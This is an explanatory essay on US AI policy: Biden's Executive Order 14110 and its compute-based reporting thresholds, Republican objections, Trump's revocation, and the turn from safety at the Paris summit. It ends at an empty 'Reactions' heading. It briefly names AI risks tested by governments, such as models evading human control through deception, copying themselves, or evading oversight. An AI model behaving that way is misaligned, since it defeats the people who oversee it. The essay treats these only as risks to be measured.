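# Trump's Revocation of Biden's AI Executive Order and the Turn from Safety at the Paris AI Summit

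## Biden's Executive Order 14110 and the Bletchley summit

Executive Order 14110, "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence", was President Joe Biden's main attempt to govern AI. He signed it on October 30, 2023. Two days later, the British government opened the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Both reflected the view that governments should find out what the most capable AI models can do, and what harm they could cause, before the models spread. President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term. Three weeks later, Vice President JD Vance told a successor summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety.

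An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies. The Constitution does not mention such orders, and no statute gives presidents a general power to issue them, as Richards explains in *Executive Orders* (2021). An order has the force of law only where it draws on a power the president already holds, either from Article II of the Constitution or by delegation from Congress. Courts can review whether a president has exceeded that power. Congress can cancel the legal effect of an order that rests on a delegated power, and a president cannot use an order to spend money that Congress has not appropriated.

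A later president can also revoke an executive order. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) gives the example of a 1992 order in which George H. W. Bush required federal contractors to tell their employees that the law did not oblige them to join a union. Bill Clinton reversed that order in 1993, George W. Bush reversed Clinton's in 2001, and Barack Obama reversed Bush's in 2009, each within weeks of taking office. Statutes and finished regulations are harder to undo. Repealing a statute takes a vote of Congress, and an agency must normally go through a new round of public notice and comment to withdraw a regulation. Biden had no general AI statute to rely on, and Congress still had not enacted broad federal authority to regulate AI as of June 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*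 (2025). The part of Biden's order that affected AI developers most directly, a reporting requirement in section 4.2, was still being turned into a regulation when he left office.

### Section 4.2: the duty to report

The duty in section 4.2 of the order rested on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, during the Korean War. The Commerce Department carried out the duty under section 705 of the act, which allows the president to demand information from any person to administer the law, including for studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. Section 4.2 did not use the act's two best-known powers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), these let a president make companies put federal contracts first, and let the government offer loans and purchases to expand industries that national defense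 needs.

Commerce explained the link to defense in a Federal Register notice (2024). It said that makers of military equipment, surveillance devices and security software were already building AI models into their products, and that larger models would make those products more capable. The government therefore needed to know how many companies were developing such models, whether the models were reliable enough for uses where an accident could kill, and whether hostile actors could disable, steal or misuse them.

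Critics thought this stretched a wartime law. Bullock (2024), in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, writes that presidents had mostly used section 705 for one-off surveys of particular industries, including one on artificial intelligence in 1994. Open-ended reporting was new. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian advocacy group, argued that an emergency statute should not be used for non-emergency purposes with no direct tie to defense production. Bullock replies that nothing in the act limits surveys to a single occasion, and that Congress has widened its definition of "national defense" to include critical infrastructure and homeland security. Bullock adds that presidents of both parties have used the act well outside arms production, for instance to supply California with natural gas during the 2000–2001 energy crisis. The reply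 is strong on the wording of the statute but, as Bullock concedes, does not settle whether the use was wise. No AI developer ever took the legal question to court. Republican politicians raised a broader objection to the order, which became the case for revoking it.

Biden gave Commerce 90 days to impose the disclosure duty on two groups. The first was companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, a potential "dual-use foundation model". The order's text in the Federal Register, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), defines this as a model with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) that works across many contexts and performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gives three examples of such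 tasks: making it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; finding and exploiting software flaws automatically; and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer added safeguards for users. The second group was any company or individual that acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster. Bloomberg Law's *Biden's AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023) named OpenAI, Microsoft and Google among the companies that would have to disclose.

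Cluster owners had to report where each cluster was and how much computing power it held. Model developers owed the government more:

- their current and planned training activities, with the physical and digital security around them;
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they protected them (the weights are the trained parameters, so whoever copies them has the model);
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws, and what the company had done in response.

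The tests were to follow guidance from the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Until that guidance existed, companies had to report the results of any tests they had already run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy itself. Section 4.2 did not set a passing score or require a license, so a company whose model did badly had to report the result but could still release the model.

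### The thresholds, with an example

Because a definition based on dangerous abilities is hard to apply to a model that nobody has trained yet, the order used computing power as a stand-in until Commerce could set better conditions. Reporting applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (single steps of arithmetic), or more than 10^23 if the training data were primarily biological sequences such as DNA. The threshold for clusters was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, for machines in one data center connected by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second. At its maximum speed, such a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or 11.6 days. At 40 percent of that speed, which is closer to what large training runs achieve, it would need about a month. Morrison Foerster's *The AI Executive Order* points out that the interim thresholds did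 not expressly require a model to meet the dual-use definition as well, so on a plain reading coverage depended only on the computing thresholds.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, makes a convenient test because Meta published the figures. The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. A common rule of thumb puts the cost of training at six operations per parameter per token: two when the model makes a prediction and four when the training program works out how to correct it. (Commerce later proposed to count in the same way, with one multiplication plus one addition as two operations.) That gives

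6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations,

which matches the total in Meta's own technical report. It is 38 percent of the threshold, so Llama 3.1 would not have triggered a report. Meta would have had to train the same model on about 41 trillion tokens to cross the line. The cluster falls short as well. Meta used up to 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each capable of about 10^15 operations per second at the precision Meta chose, for a total near 1.6 × 10^19, a sixth of the cluster threshold.

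The biological threshold was a thousand times lower, and models had begun to exceed it. The startup EvolutionaryScale reported that training ESM3, its 2024 protein model, took just over 10^24 operations, ten times the threshold.

The threshold for general models was aimed at the next generation. The Commerce Department wrote in September 2024 that it "currently exceeds all or virtually all models in use", and estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters. But companies that only intended to build such a model also had to report, so the government would learn of a very large training run before it began.

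### The rest of the order

Section 4.2 takes up fewer than three of the order's 36 pages in the Federal Register, and about half of it is about foreign customers of American cloud companies. Elsewhere in the order, Biden assigned dozens of tasks, most with deadlines.

The order gave NIST 270 days to write guidelines for secure AI development and red-teaming, and directed the Energy Department to build tools for checking whether models could contribute to nuclear, biological or chemical threats. Agencies that fund life-science research were to require grant holders to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders. The order also directed the Commerce Department to study ways of labeling AI-generated content and to consult the public on models whose weights anyone can download.

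On civil rights, the order directed the attorney general to report on AI in sentencing, parole and policing. The Labor Department was to issue guidance against discrimination by hiring software, and the Housing Department was to do the same for tenant-screening software. For workers, the order called for a study of federal support for people who lose jobs to AI, and for a reminder to employers that they must still pay staff under AI monitoring for all their hours. On privacy, the White House budget office was to identify the personal data that agencies buy from brokers. Each agency was to appoint a chief AI officer and follow minimum safeguards wherever its own AI affected people's rights or safety. The order also discouraged agencies from banning generative AI outright.

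The order's wording reflects the limits of the president's authority. Cabinet departments "shall" act, but independent regulators such as the Federal Communications Commission and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau are only "encouraged" to. The order's definition of "agency" excludes these regulators, which Congress has given some independence from the White House.

### Bletchley, November 1 and 2, 2023

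Biden signed the order on a Monday, and the summit opened two days later. The order directed the State Department to lead work on an international framework for managing AI's risks, and promised to promote safety principles with other nations, "including our competitors". In a speech at the US embassy in London on the summit's first day, Vice President Kamala Harris presented the administration's domestic policies as a model for global ones. She also argued that AI safety should cover harms to individuals, such as a patient losing health coverage because of a faulty algorithm, as well as threats to humanity as a whole.

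In the same speech, Harris announced a US AI Safety Institute within NIST. Executive Order 14110 does not name such a body, but it had told NIST to develop testing guidelines, a task the institute then took on. Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had announced a UK AI Safety Institute the week before and launched it at the summit, building on a government taskforce that was already examining advanced models. Both institutes were set up to test such models and develop the science of testing them. Neither could legally compel a company to hand over a model, so they depended on companies agreeing to give them access. Both governments renamed their institutes in 2025.

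On the first day, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration. It recognized a "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, whether intended or not, and placed a particularly strong responsibility for safety on the companies developing them. The signatories committed to identifying shared risks and building a common scientific understanding of them. They also agreed to develop domestic policies in proportion to those risks, including more openness from developers and better testing tools, while accepting that national approaches might differ. They promised to support an international network of safety research and to meet again. The declaration was not legally binding. On the second day, a smaller group of governments, which did not include China, reached a voluntary agreement with leading AI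 companies that governments should have a part in testing new models before and after release.

### What had been done by January 2025

On January 26, 2024, two days before the order's 90-day deadline, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles export controls and industry surveys, sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning dual-use foundation models. The Defense Production Act keeps the answers confidential, so outsiders cannot judge how much the government learned from them.

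The guidance came largely on schedule. In March 2024 the budget office told agencies that by December 1 they had to apply safeguards to AI that affected rights or safety, or stop using it. On July 26, the 270-day deadline, NIST published guides on managing the risks of generative AI and on secure development, and the US AI Safety Institute released draft advice on preventing the misuse of dual-use foundation models. A national security memorandum on AI followed in October.

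In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after their release. The institute and its British counterpart tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1, and published both sets of results before the end of the year. The agreements were voluntary and did not depend on the order's reporting requirement.

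The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) announced a draft rule on September 9, 2024, more than ten months after Biden signed the order, that would turn the one-off survey into a regular requirement. Companies would have to notify the bureau every quarter of any training run above 10^26 operations that they were carrying out or planned within six months, and of any cluster over the limit. They would have 30 days to answer the bureau's follow-up questions. The draft raised the network speed that defined a cluster from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, dropped the condition that all the machines share one data center, and left biological models to a separate survey. The bureau estimated that the paperwork would take all companies together 5,000 hours a year.

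Anthropic and OpenAI objected to details of the reporting requirements, but neither opposed mandatory reporting itself. Anthropic, according to Bullock, asked for reports twice a year instead of four times, more time to answer, and tighter security for the information. OpenAI wanted the questions standardized and limited to national security. Bullock expected the bureau to adopt an amended version of the requirements soon, unless the next administration changed course.

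Comments closed on October 11, less than four weeks before the presidential election. The rule was still unfinished in mid-November, according to its entry in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Commerce never issued a final version, so when Trump revoked the order in January, no reporting regulation was in force for the new administration to repeal.

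## The Republican case against the order, its revocation and its replacement

Trump had been promising to revoke the order for more than a year before he did so. Industry objected even earlier. On the day Biden signed the order, Carl Szabo of the internet trade group NetChoice called it a "back-door regulatory scheme" in the group's *Biden Releases AI Red Tape Wishlist in New Executive Order*. At a rally late in 2023, Trump pledged to repeal the order and to ban the use of AI to censor Americans' speech, according to Defense One's *Trump pledges to ax Biden's AI-safety order* (2024). The pledge to repeal entered the party platform in July 2024. In two sentences, the Republican Party (2024) called the order "dangerous", said it hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas", and promised AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing" in its place. The Republican National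 Committee gave no further detail about its reasons or the policies it favored.

The detailed arguments came from state attorneys general, Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, and a House hearing on March 21, 2024, transcribed in *White House Overreach on AI* (House Committee on Oversight and Accountability, 2024). Few of these critics rejected the whole order. Nancy Mace, the South Carolina Republican who chaired the hearing, said she was glad of its provisions to build up the government's AI workforce.

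### Whether the Defense Production Act allowed it

In February 2024, 20 Republican attorneys general wrote to the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, to object to the reporting requirement. They argued that the Defense Production Act lets a president order the production of materials for military defense but not supervise a developing technology, according to a summary by the Utah Attorney General, who led the group. Mace said at the hearing that the act's powers were meant for war or a temporary emergency, and that using them for AI had no natural end date because AI was not going away.

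Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes new technologies, made the argument more fully at the hearing. He said that American companies already led the world in AI, so nothing threatened the supply that the act exists to protect, and that reporting would not increase that supply. When a congressman asked what goods the order directed companies to produce, he answered that they had to produce documents full of sensitive commercial information.

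Commerce replied in its Federal Register notice that it needed the information to decide whether to stimulate the development of such models or support particular types. On that reasoning, a survey comes before any production measure and need not produce anything itself. At the hearing, Chilson and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, were asked whether the government had ever used the act to extract information from companies. Both said they knew of no earlier case, but Commerce had surveyed many industries this way, including AI in 1994.

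Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, a brief for the free-market Mercatus Center, makes the legal case with more care. Mehra argues that presidents have properly used the act for tangible goods in real crises, and applies this test to both parties, counting Trump's 2020 order to keep meat plants open and Biden's measures on baby formula as misuses. Mehra accepts that Biden "plausibly derived" the reporting duty from the act's information-gathering clause, but objects that Biden justified it partly by worries about discrimination and lost jobs, which have no direct connection to defense. But the passages Mehra quotes to support this objection come from the order's opening statements of purpose and principle, while the reporting duty itself, in Section 4.2, covered security, weapons and loss of control.

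The remaining, narrower dispute is whether a power to survey industry can support permanent reporting. In February 2026 Trump's own Pentagon chief, Pete Hegseth, threatened to use the same act against Anthropic, probably under a stronger title that lets a president compel companies to act. Lawfare called this "an enormous escalation" from Biden's use of the information-gathering title.

### Whether the president bypassed Congress

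Thierer's main complaint, made in the Washington Examiner's *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters* (2024), was that the White House had tried "to make AI laws by executive decree". Thierer also told the trade publication Nextgov/FCW, in an article that Defense One carried, that the order had politicized AI and derailed growing bipartisan momentum for legislation. Chilson told the House that the order was 88 times as long as the median executive order and required 136 reports, guidance documents and other products. The only longer orders in American history contained the military's court-martial manual.

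Gerald Connolly of Virginia, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, replied that a branch of government that fails to act leaves a vacuum. The current Congress had passed 31 laws, Connolly said, half of them to name post offices, and none of the 28 AI bills that Chilson mentioned was among them. William Timmons, a South Carolina Republican, agreed that Congress needed to act on AI but denied that its slowness gave the president a right to legislate. Timmons was correct in principle, but most of Chilson's 136 items were instructions to federal agencies, which a president can give without a new law. The objection is strong only against duties placed on private companies, and there it depends on how far the Defense Production Act reaches.

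The claim that Biden derailed legislation is harder to support. FedScoop's *Senate Commerce Committee advances several bills on AI* reported that the committee advanced several bipartisan AI bills on July 31, 2024, nine months after the order. Cruz, the committee's senior Republican, proposed rescinding Biden's order at the same meeting, so the order had become a partisan issue. But Congress had not passed a general AI law before the order either.

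### Whether it protected large companies

Cruz argued that the biggest AI companies would benefit most. In remarks published as the Senate Commerce Committee's *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*, he said that well-connected companies exaggerate the danger of their products, place former employees in government to write the rules, and then applaud rules that burden their competitors. He called this regulatory capture and said it would drive innovation to China. The attorneys general also warned of entrenching large incumbents, and Vance made a version of the argument in Paris in 2025.

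Cruz's criticism does not fit the figures for the reporting requirement. Commerce estimated that at most 15 companies were above the thresholds and described them all as well-resourced. If 15 companies shared the expected 5,000 hours of paperwork equally, each would spend about 333 hours a year, or two months of one employee's time. At $500 an hour, that comes to $167,000. Based on the chip time that Meta reported for Llama 3.1, training a model at the general threshold would take about 81 million hours on an H100 chip. At $2 an hour, that would be $160 million, roughly a thousand times the cost of the paperwork. Commerce classed a company in this sector as a small business only if its annual revenue was no more than $47 million.

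Large companies also wanted lighter reporting requirements. CCIA (2024), a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, called quarterly reports too heavy a burden. It asked for annual or twice-yearly reports and for 60 days, instead of 30, to answer follow-up questions.

The threshold for biological models is a better example for Cruz's argument, though he did not use it. It was set at a thousandth of the computing power of the general threshold, so a training run that crossed it might cost only $160,000, and a startup, EvolutionaryScale, had already exceeded it. Commerce left biological models out of its draft rule, so the burden the threshold would have placed on small laboratories is unknown.

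Cruz also objected to more than section 4.2. In an earlier statement, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Attempts to Regulate the Totality of the Internet Will Hurt US Prosperity*, he complained that "supposedly-optional" best practices would become a regulatory system. Voluntary guidance can indeed become an expectation that only companies with large legal departments find easy to meet. Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, the Democrats' witness in the House, predicted instead that clear baselines would help companies by giving them certainty, but the order was revoked before either claim could be tested.

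Mace raised the more practical worry that a government file on the most powerful models and computing clusters would give foreign spies a list of targets. Hackers had broken into Raimondo's own email account in 2023. The act restricts publication of what companies submit, but that restriction does not stop hackers. Commerce called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how to collect and store it.

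### Equity and speech

The platform did not identify the order's "Radical Leftwing ideas". Other Republicans who made this complaint usually meant its provisions on discrimination and its references to disinformation. Cruz said officials' talk of stopping bias, misinformation or discrimination in AI was code for "speech police". According to Fox News, the attorneys general feared the government would use its control over AI to censor answers in the name of fighting disinformation.

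The order gave the government little power to do that. Biden listed disinformation among AI's possible harms in the opening section, but did not tell any agency to decide which statements were false. Defense One noted that the order did not deal with social media moderation, apart from its push for watermarks and standards for AI-generated content. Section 4.2 required companies to hand over safety test results, and Chilson feared that people would avoid using AI to say things the government might dislike. He was predicting how officials might misuse information, since the order gave them no power to change a model's answers.

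On discrimination, the parties disagreed about values as well as facts. Turner Lee praised Biden for using the word "equity" and argued that people cannot challenge a decision about credit, housing or criminal justice if they do not know how an algorithm made it. David Brody of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law warned in the Defense One article that without the order, agencies would be "flying blind" about whether their systems worked or were simply deciding by race or sex. In Ipsos polling from the fall of 2023, more than 70 percent of both Democrats and Republicans supported many of the order's initiatives, such as tests to make sure AI systems are safe, but Republicans were less supportive of the policies on criminal justice and health care.

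### January 20, 2025: Executive Order 14148

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 within hours of taking office, along with 77 of Biden's other orders and memoranda, in Section 2 of the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). It is item (ggg), the 59th on the list, between an order on COVID-19 vaccination and one on sanctions in the West Bank. In the introduction, Trump criticizes diversity programs, open borders and "climate extremism" but does not mention AI.

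The White House's January 23 fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025), wrongly credits that day's new order, Executive Order 14179, with revoking Biden's. Trump had revoked Biden's order three days earlier, and the new order refers to "the revoked Executive Order 14110". Fortune (2025) reported the sequence correctly.

The revocation ended compulsory reporting because Commerce no longer had an instruction to require it. The department still had the power to survey AI companies, because Trump left in place both legal bases for its draft rule: section 705 of the Defense Production Act and a 2012 order in which President Obama delegated the act's powers to federal departments.

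Most of the order's other tasks were already complete. *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO* (2025), a January 22 client alert from the law firm Wiley, notes that agencies had reported meeting their goals, apart from a few deadlines that fell in 2025. An unnamed source at a technology trade association had told Nextgov/FCW the previous summer that repeal would probably be "inconsequential" outside the reporting requirement. Finished regulations also stayed in force, including a rule that applies nondiscrimination requirements to AI in health programs, which Defense One counted among the order's results.

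Several related policies survived for a time:

- Executive Order 14141, which Biden signed in January 2025, planned the leasing of federal land for AI data centers. Trump revoked it on July 23, 2025, and replaced it with his own order on data center permits.
- Executive Order 14144, on cybersecurity, came out the same month and included research on using AI for defense against hackers. Trump amended it in June 2025 instead of revoking it.
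- The national security memorandum on AI of October 2024 was not on the list of 78. Section 3(c) of Trump's order told the national security adviser to review all of Biden's national security memoranda and recommend within 45 days which to rescind. The administration had announced no decision on the AI memorandum by July 2025.

### January 23: Executive Order 14179

Trump's replacement order fills less than two pages of the Federal Register, compared with 36 for Biden's. It imposes no duties on companies. It mentions safety only when it cites the title of Biden's order, and it does not mention risk.

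Section 1 of the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". It also says the order revokes certain existing AI policies, but it does not name any, and no later clause revokes one directly. Section 2 makes it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security.

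Section 3 of Trump's order takes its definition of AI from the same federal statute that Biden's order had used. Chilson had told the House that Biden's definition was so broad that it covered everyday software, perhaps even formulas in complicated spreadsheets. The breadth mattered less in Trump's order, which did not direct agencies to develop new rules for AI products.

Section 4 gave Trump's science adviser, national security adviser and special adviser for AI and crypto 180 days to write an AI Action Plan. The AI and crypto post was new, and Trump gave it to the investor David Sacks. The plan was due on July 22, 2025, and came out a day later.

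Section 5(a) required the same officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and identify anything that conflicted with the new policy. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, or propose to do so. If that took time, they had to grant whatever exemptions the existing rules allowed in the meantime. The review had to begin immediately but had no deadline, and each step had to be "consistent with applicable law", so an agency still could not cancel a regulation without the usual procedure. Executive Order 14148 had already assigned a similar review to Trump's domestic and economic policy advisers, and the new order gave the AI part to officials who specialized in the subject.

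Section 5(b) sets a firmer deadline, giving the White House budget office 60 days to revise two memoranda, M-24-10 on how agencies use AI and M-24-18 on how they buy it. Section 6 contains standard legal language, including a statement that the order gives no one a right to sue.

### Reactions and the April memoranda

Supporters presented the change as lifting a restraint on AI development. In its fact sheet, the White House described Biden's requirements as "onerous and unnecessary government control" and noted that Trump had signed the first executive order on AI in 2019. Leading companies showed no sign of wanting to contest the revocation. On January 21, the day after it, the heads of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank joined Trump at the White House to announce Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on AI data centers.

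Other responses were more cautious. Wiley told its clients that many of the projects Biden had started faced an uncertain future. Mehra, whose brief appeared the same month, opposed the reporting requirement but wanted the president to keep using the Defense Production Act for AI in ways the statute clearly allowed.

Critics had objected to repeal when the platform came out. Brian Chen of the research nonprofit Data & Society called the idea "an abysmal policy decision", saying AI was already harming people in workplaces, schools and the housing market. Divyansh Kaushik of American Policy Ventures made an argument that even opponents of regulation might accept. Kaushik said the order was mostly about gathering information, and that without that information Congress would find it harder to design good laws later.

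The budget office issued its replacement memoranda on April 3, ten days late. They changed less than the campaign had suggested. M-25-21, on the use of AI, kept the chief AI officers and merged Biden's categories of rights-affecting and safety-affecting AI into one, "high-impact AI". Agencies still had to test these systems before use, assess their effects, monitor them and provide human oversight. They had a year to comply or stop using any system that fell short. The impact assessments still covered privacy and civil rights, but the budget office dropped the separate duties to assess effects on equity and reduce algorithmic discrimination, so Brody's warning about agencies flying blind proved partly right. M-25-22, on purchasing, encouraged agencies to buy American AI and avoid depending on a single supplier.

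## The Paris summit: Vance's speech, the unsigned declaration and the reactions

The international AI summits began to move away from their focus on safety in May 2024, eight months before Trump returned to office. That month South Korea and Britain hosted the second summit, partly in Seoul and partly online. They added innovation and inclusivity to the agenda, according to *The AI Seoul Summit*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Some critics complained that the extra topics diluted what had made the first summit, at Bletchley Park, unusual.

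The most specific promises at Seoul were still about safety. Sixteen AI companies agreed that by the next summit, in France, they would publish frameworks for measuring the risks of their most advanced models, if they had not already done so. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* announced that 27 countries and the European Union would also try to define when a model's abilities posed "severe risks". Their examples included helping someone make a biological weapon and evading human oversight. They aimed to have proposals to discuss in France.

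France chose a title for the summit without the word "safety" before the American election. On May 21, 2024, 24 weeks before the vote, ten national leaders and the EU issued the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (UK government, 2024), whose last paragraph looks forward to "the upcoming AI Action Summit to be held in France". The Biden administration joined the declaration. In July the French organizer, Anne Bouverot, explained the choice of title on the Washington AI Network podcast (2024). She said that "safety" tends to focus on risks and stops people from being "on the front foot", and that after two summits the public needed to see results. She also said that nobody yet knew who would win the American election.

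The summit's new title predates Trump's victory, so the victory can't have caused it. France had its own reasons for the change. According to Neuillé's *From Safety To Action* (2025), the French government wanted to attract investors and protect Mistral, the country's leading AI startup, and had earlier tried to loosen the EU's AI Act for the same purpose. The official program had five themes: AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI (which included safety), and global governance.

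| | Bletchley, November 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | Paris, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | AI Safety Summit | AI Seoul Summit | AI Action Summit |
| Size | At most 100 people, from about 30 countries | A "mini summit" with the same invitation list | More than 1,000 people, from more than 100 countries |
| Signatories | 28 countries and the EU | Leaders: 10 countries and the EU. Ministers: 27 countries and the EU | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission, on Canada's official copy |
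| United States | Signed | Signed both texts | Refused |
| United Kingdom | Signed | Signed both texts | Refused |
| China | Signed | Signed neither text | Signed |

### Vance's speech, February 11, 2025

Vance spoke for about 15 minutes on the summit's second day, in his first foreign address as vice president. According to the transcript, Vance's *Remarks* (2025), he thanked the co-hosts, President Emmanuel Macron of France and Prime Minister Narendra Modi of India, and then said his subject was AI opportunity, not the safety theme that had given the Bletchley summit its name. He thought conferences on new technology were often too self-conscious and too averse to risk.

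He then announced four points:

1. The administration would keep American AI the "gold standard" worldwide and make the United States the partner other countries chose.
2. Excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off.
3. American AI had to stay free of ideological bias, and the administration would not let it become a tool for authoritarian censorship.
4. AI policy would favor workers, because AI would make people more productive and would "never replace human beings".

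Vance cited Trump's "recent executive order on AI", meaning Executive Order 14179, and said the resulting action plan would avoid "an overly precautionary regulatory regime". He invited other governments to follow the same model if it suited them. He did not mention Biden's order or its revocation.

He also repeated Senator Cruz's argument that the most aggressive demands for regulation often come from companies already ahead in the market. He said that when a "massive incumbent" asks for safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the incumbent. That question is reasonable for any proposed rule, but Vance named no company or rule, and events in Paris gave his generalization little support. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* reports that many companies had kept the safety commitments they made at Seoul, but that none presented its safety framework at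 the event. They showed new products instead. Anthropic did ask governments to enforce openness about safety plans, so Vance's description fits one leading developer better than the industry as a whole.

Vance's criticism of Europe concerned two older laws. He said the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, forced American companies to take down content and police "so-called misinformation". He argued that protecting a child from a predator online was different from stopping an adult from reading an opinion that a government considered false. He said the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, burdened small firms with endless legal costs, and that some had blocked European users to avoid them. He did not name the AI Act, whose first provisions had taken effect nine days earlier, but he said America "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments tightening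 rules on its technology companies.

Vance made his harshest remark about safety while discussing energy: "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". He said countries would win it by building power plants and chip factories.

His warning about authoritarian governments concerned a danger from AI. He said that some of these regimes had stolen AI and used it for military intelligence, surveillance and propaganda. He promised to protect American AI and chips from theft and misuse, and to keep adversaries from gaining capabilities "that threaten all of our people". He said that countries that bought subsidized technology from such regimes were chaining themselves to "an authoritarian master". He did not name China, but his examples, surveillance cameras and 5G equipment, pointed to it. Several governments in the audience had closer relations with Beijing than he recommended,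 and France had issued a joint statement with China on AI risks in May 2024, as Neuillé notes.

Vance closed with a story about holding the sword of the Marquis de Lafayette, the French officer who fought in the American Revolution. He said that such weapons, like AI, are dangerous in the wrong hands and tools of liberty in the right ones. He then qualified his opening remarks, saying they did not mean that "all concerns about safety go out the window, but focus matters". He therefore ranked safety below opportunity without dismissing it entirely, but he offered no policy for the unintended harm from advanced models that the Bletchley Declaration had recognized.

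### The declaration and the two refusals

The Paris declaration lists six priorities: wider access to AI, trustworthy AI, innovation without market concentration, good effects on jobs, sustainability, and international cooperation. It includes few concrete actions. Some founding members launched a platform to support AI projects in the public interest. The signatories welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use, run with the International Energy Agency, and called for a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs.

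On safety, the signatories commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments companies had made there. The word "risks" appears once in the declaration, in reference to the integrity of information. The declaration doesn't mention the severe-risk thresholds that 27 countries had promised at Seoul to work on.

Washington did not remove the thresholds from the declaration. *Leaked*, from the AI policy newsletter Transformer, published a draft dated January 30, 2025, that was nearly identical to the final text. The draft already lacked the thresholds and included references to diversity and sustainability that the new administration was likely to reject. EU member states finished approving the statement on the evening of February 6, five days before Vance spoke, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025). Transformer traced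 the omission to the French organizers and reported that Bouverot had recently dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction". But no government that had agreed to work on the thresholds, including Biden's, got them into the text.

Sources differ on the number of signatories. The copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada lists 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission, 60 in total. The Brussels Times' *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI* (2025) also gives 58 countries. New America's *An Inside Look into the Paris AI Summit* (2025) gives 60 countries, perhaps by including the two regional bodies. CSIS counts 61 countries and regional blocs together, while Climate Action counts 61 countries and adds the two bodies to reach 63. HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* gives the highest figure, 64. According to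 Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025), Macron's office said on the day that more countries might still sign, which probably explains some of the variation.

Neither the United States nor Britain immediately gave its reasons. CSIS says the Americans reportedly objected to the emphasis on multilateralism and to the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. A source close to the organizers told PYMNTS, a business news site, that the administration resisted strict regulation. The first account fits the text better, because the declaration would not have regulated anyone. The Biden administration had accepted similar language nine months earlier when it joined the Seoul Declaration, which called for gender diversity, environmentally sustainable technology and cooperation through the United Nations.

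Britain gave almost the opposite reason. A government spokesperson told the BBC (*UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*) that Britain agreed with much of the declaration, but that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal sufficiently with the challenge AI posed to national security. Both criticisms are accurate, but Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found it hard to identify anything in the text that the government disagreed with.

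Observers disagreed about whether Britain was following Washington. A contributor to the University of Oxford's *Expert Comment* thought Britain had refused to sign partly to align itself strategically with the United States. Before the summit, Herbie Bradley, a former employee of the UK AI Safety Institute, had told Transformer that Britain should strongly consider declining to sign if the Americans did. *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, published by the British defense think tank RUSI, suggested instead that Britain might be defending what it had begun at Bletchley. Britain did sign other agreements in Paris, including one on sustainability, so it did not share the reported American objection to that subject. That makes its stated reasons more believable, but it may still have wanted to avoid standing apart from Washington. *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility*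 (2025), published by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, argued that the decision damaged the country's standing on AI whatever the motive.

### Reactions

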